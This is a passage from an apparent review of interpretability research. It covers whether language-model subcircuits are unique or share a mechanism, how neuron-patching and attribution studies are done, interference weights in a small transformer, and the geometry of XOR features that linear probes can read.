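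In 20 runs on the name task, the subcircuits averaged 928 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, and these 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Just three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP block to one late attention head and on to the output, gave it 86.7% of the time.

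Cutting any one of the three connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. One cut already breaks a chain, so the drop after a second cut must involve other routes that use these connections. The search found no subcircuit above 80% accuracy without the three connections until the researchers split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. Whether a part looks indispensable therefore depends on how researchers define the task.

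The overlap between subcircuits also depends on how closely they have to match the model. With another search method, the least similar subcircuits shared 34% of their connections when they had to reproduce the model's full output probabilities, but 6.4% when they only had to favour the right name. Thresholding the answers in the XOR networks also loosened the match required, so extra subcircuits qualified. Chen and colleagues offer a related theoretical explanation. If each connection adds a little to the right name's lead over the wrong one, a vast number of subsets of connections can produce a positive lead.

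These results show that each subcircuit can do the task on its own. They are weaker evidence that the intact model uses all of them, because the search may assemble a working subcircuit from parts that normally do something else.

### Trying every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* comes closest to the toy enumeration because it tests all 4,096 subsets of 12 MLP neurons selected for each question. The questions have two steps, such as who killed the father of The Lion King's main character, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the correct final answer is Scar. The study copies in the neurons' activations from a prompt that only requires naming the main character. The answer counts as flipped if the model then scores Simba higher than Scar.

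| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The subsets that share no neuron are probably parts of one combined effect, not rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, and the answer flips when their total exceeds the right answer's lead. If each of the 12 neurons reduced the lead by 1, any three could overcome a lead of 2.5, so there would be four separate groups that flip the answer. A lead of 7.5 would take eight neurons, and any two groups of eight would overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4, but for only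 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The study chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

The same paper shows how a standard control can mislead. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either. Their activations were nearly constant, so the model depended on them even though they carried no information specific to the question.

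### Whether the subcircuits compute the same thing

Two subcircuits with different connections may run the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the correct output is the target. The words came from one of four frequency ranges or, in a control condition, from a mix of frequencies. The researchers extracted three subcircuits per condition from each model, 75 in total. They removed every connection that barely affected the output when they replaced its value with one from a scrambled prompt.

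In the largest model, subcircuits from different conditions shared 37% of their connections on average, and subcircuits from the same condition shared 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the extraction with new examples, not from word frequency.

The most informative test starts with the connections found in all five conditions and adds those found in only one. If the added connections belonged to a mechanism for rare words, for example, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. In every model except the smallest, connections found in at least three conditions recovered 99% of the gain from the full subcircuits.

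The researchers also checked that their method can detect different computations. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. Subcircuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections, compared with 21% for different rules. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

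This makes a good case that the copying subcircuits perform the same computation. The researchers also swapped the whole residual stream at the last position between prompts with words of different frequencies, but this test provides less evidence. IIA was at least 0.94 in the four larger models, but the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the residual stream probably contains the answer, so the swap would work regardless of how the model computed it.

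The way researchers run a subcircuit can also hide how incomplete it is. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for the subcircuit made of the connections common to all conditions.

*Explanation Multiplicity* reaches the opposite conclusion about GPT-2 small and the name task. It varies the analysis instead of the input, using different combinations of search objective, replacement value, scoring metric, size threshold, prompts and random sample. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a subcircuit, and the median pair of subcircuits shared 4% of their connections. The study then summarises each subcircuit in a short statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. Pairs of these statements differed 73% of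 the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the subcircuits. When size was held fixed and only location was compared, the statements still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random subcircuits of the same sizes. So the searches find something real, but two competent researchers could still disagree about where it is.

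The paper also argues that the subcircuits compute different things, because they fail on different examples. Two subcircuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015.

The figures in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are compatible with the same pattern. It reports that pairs of subcircuits in the four larger models agree on 78% to 93% of examples. Given their average accuracies of 88% to 96%, two subcircuits with independent errors would agree about as often, on 79% to 92% of examples. The apparent conflict between the papers is therefore mainly about how to interpret independent errors.

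Failures on different inputs do not necessarily mean different computations, because two copies of one mechanism with different parts missing would also fail on different inputs. Many of the 7,561 subcircuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* also hardly perform the task, since 2,492 of them have only ten connections and subcircuits of the least accurate sizes were right about half the time. A transfer test like the one on the Pythia models would be more informative, but nobody has reported one for subcircuits that differ because of the analysis settings. The evidence for a single computation is therefore good for the copying task, but the question is still open for the name task.

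### When different tasks share a subcircuit

Overlap can mislead in the other direction too, because shared components may serve different functions in different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect on the answer. A task's subcircuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons.

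| With the main attribution method | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selection that belongs to the task's subcircuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own subcircuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Subcircuits made of heads and blocks were stable, but almost equally important to every task. Subcircuits made of neurons were specific to a task, but covered little of what the model used on any one example. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so addition and a science question can depend on the same block without sharing an algorithm. The subcircuits also depended on the attribution method. Two methods applied to the same task produced subcircuits that overlapped by 23%, while one of those methods applied to different tasks produced subcircuits that overlapped by 56%.

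One of the six tasks was Boolean logic, with prompts such as "true and (false or true) =". The selected heads and blocks were much the same from one expression to the next, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. This result is hard to interpret because the models' accuracy ranged from only 57% to 88% on a task with two possible answers, so some models may have had no reliable logical mechanism to find. Consistent selection is therefore not enough to show that a subcircuit matters, even on a task with an exact truth table.

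### Large weights that do nothing useful

In the DNF networks, Adler and colleagues could read clauses directly from the signs of the weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers tested how far the weights of a language model can be trusted. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on ordinary text. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features that are easier to interpret, and calculated the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the others and on the output. These effects, about 331 million in total, are called virtual weights because the network does not store them separately.

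Virtual weights cannot all take their optimal values. The direct path from 4,096 input tokens to 4,096 output tokens has 16.8 million virtual weights, but it passes through a residual stream of only 256 numbers. The two matrices on either side of the stream contain 2.1 million parameters in total, so adjusting one virtual weight changes others. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is useless or harmful to the model. The three features stored as arrows in a plane interfere with one another in the same way.

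The researchers found a clear case in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token instead favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

Two measures separate such weights from useful ones. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed, and it is negative for harmful weights. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight that adds an amount a to the logit of one token with probability p, it is the average of

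½·p(1 − p)·a².

A large weight towards an implausible token therefore has little effect. With a = 5 and p = 0.000001, the result is about 0.00001. With a = 1 and p = 0.3, it is 0.105, more than 8,000 times as large. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and put "T" and "E" at the top.

Size was not always misleading, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to parts of Chinese characters and were helpful. Across the model, however, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but some were still harmful.

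Deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Deleting 85% raised the loss by 0.1 nats, which lowers that probability by about 10%. Pruning removes much of the noise but doesn't produce a short description, because the remaining 15% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

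Direct weights can also be misleading when another path through the network cancels their effect. One feature that is active on line breaks barely depended on position in the text, although its direct weights suggested a strong dependence. Position also affected the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions added up to a nearly constant value.

The DNF networks' training data covered every clause, but in the language model many pairs of features and outputs never matter together, and the weights alone do not show which pairs these are. Reading a mechanism from weights therefore also requires data about when the network uses those weights.

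### XORs that a probe can read

In a 2024 forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks reported that linear probes can often read the XOR of two features from a language model, even if the model has no obvious use for it. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. For example, if a is whether a statement is true and b is whether it mentions a banana, a probe for a XOR b would have to detect true statements that don't mention bananas and false statements that do.

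Geometry makes this less surprising. Write each feature as 1 or −1, so that the product ab gives their XOR with the sign reversed. The average activations for the four combinations can always be written as

average(a, b) = m + a·p + b·q + ab·r,

where m, p, q and r are vectors. The vector r is zero only if the four averages form an exact parallelogram. Any departure from that shape gives the XOR a direction of its own, and a probe can use it if r is large enough compared with the noise. The direction of a is p + r when b is 1 and p − r when b is −1, so a readable XOR also means that the model represents a slightly differently depending on b.

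There are at least three possible reasons for this:

- **Incidental readout:** The XOR is a by-product of nonlinear layers that mix many features. In Newgas's network, training asked only for ANDs, but the same neurons also supported XOR. Newgas suggests that even unrelated features could end up sharing neurons, because averaging over more neurons reduces noise.
- **Use by the model:** Later layers need the XOR, so training has produced it deliberately, as in the networks trained on XOR itself.
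- **A different basic feature:** What the researcher describes as an XOR may be a simple property to the model. If a is whether a sentence is true and b is whether it contains a negation, a XOR b is whether the claim without the negation is true. A model could easily have a use for that.

An intervention could help distinguish these accounts. Changing the activations along r should change the model's answers predictably if later layers use the XOR, but should have little effect if the XOR is incidental. Networks with random weights provide another comparison, because they can contain incidental XORs but have not learned to use them.

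Marks also pointed out that a probe for the feature a, if trained only on examples where b is 1, may learn ab instead, because the two are identical on those examples. When b is −1, a and ab have opposite values, so a probe that has learned ab will be wrong every time.

For a simple probe that uses the difference between two averages, the outcome depends on the lengths of p and r. Training finds the direction p + r. On new examples with b = −1, the feature a moves the activations along p − r, and the probe's response is proportional to

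(p + r)·(p − r) = |p|² − |r|².

The probe therefore still works as long as p is longer than r. If r is half as long as p and perpendicular to it, the response falls to 60% of its original strength but keeps the right sign. So an XOR can be readable without making the probe fail.

This fits Newgas's prediction that a penalty on large weights would make a probe favour a single input over an XOR, though the reverse holds for some choices of penalty and network. Newgas also knew of no solid example of the toy network's circuit in a real language model, so the incidental account of Marks's observation depends on toy networks and geometry.
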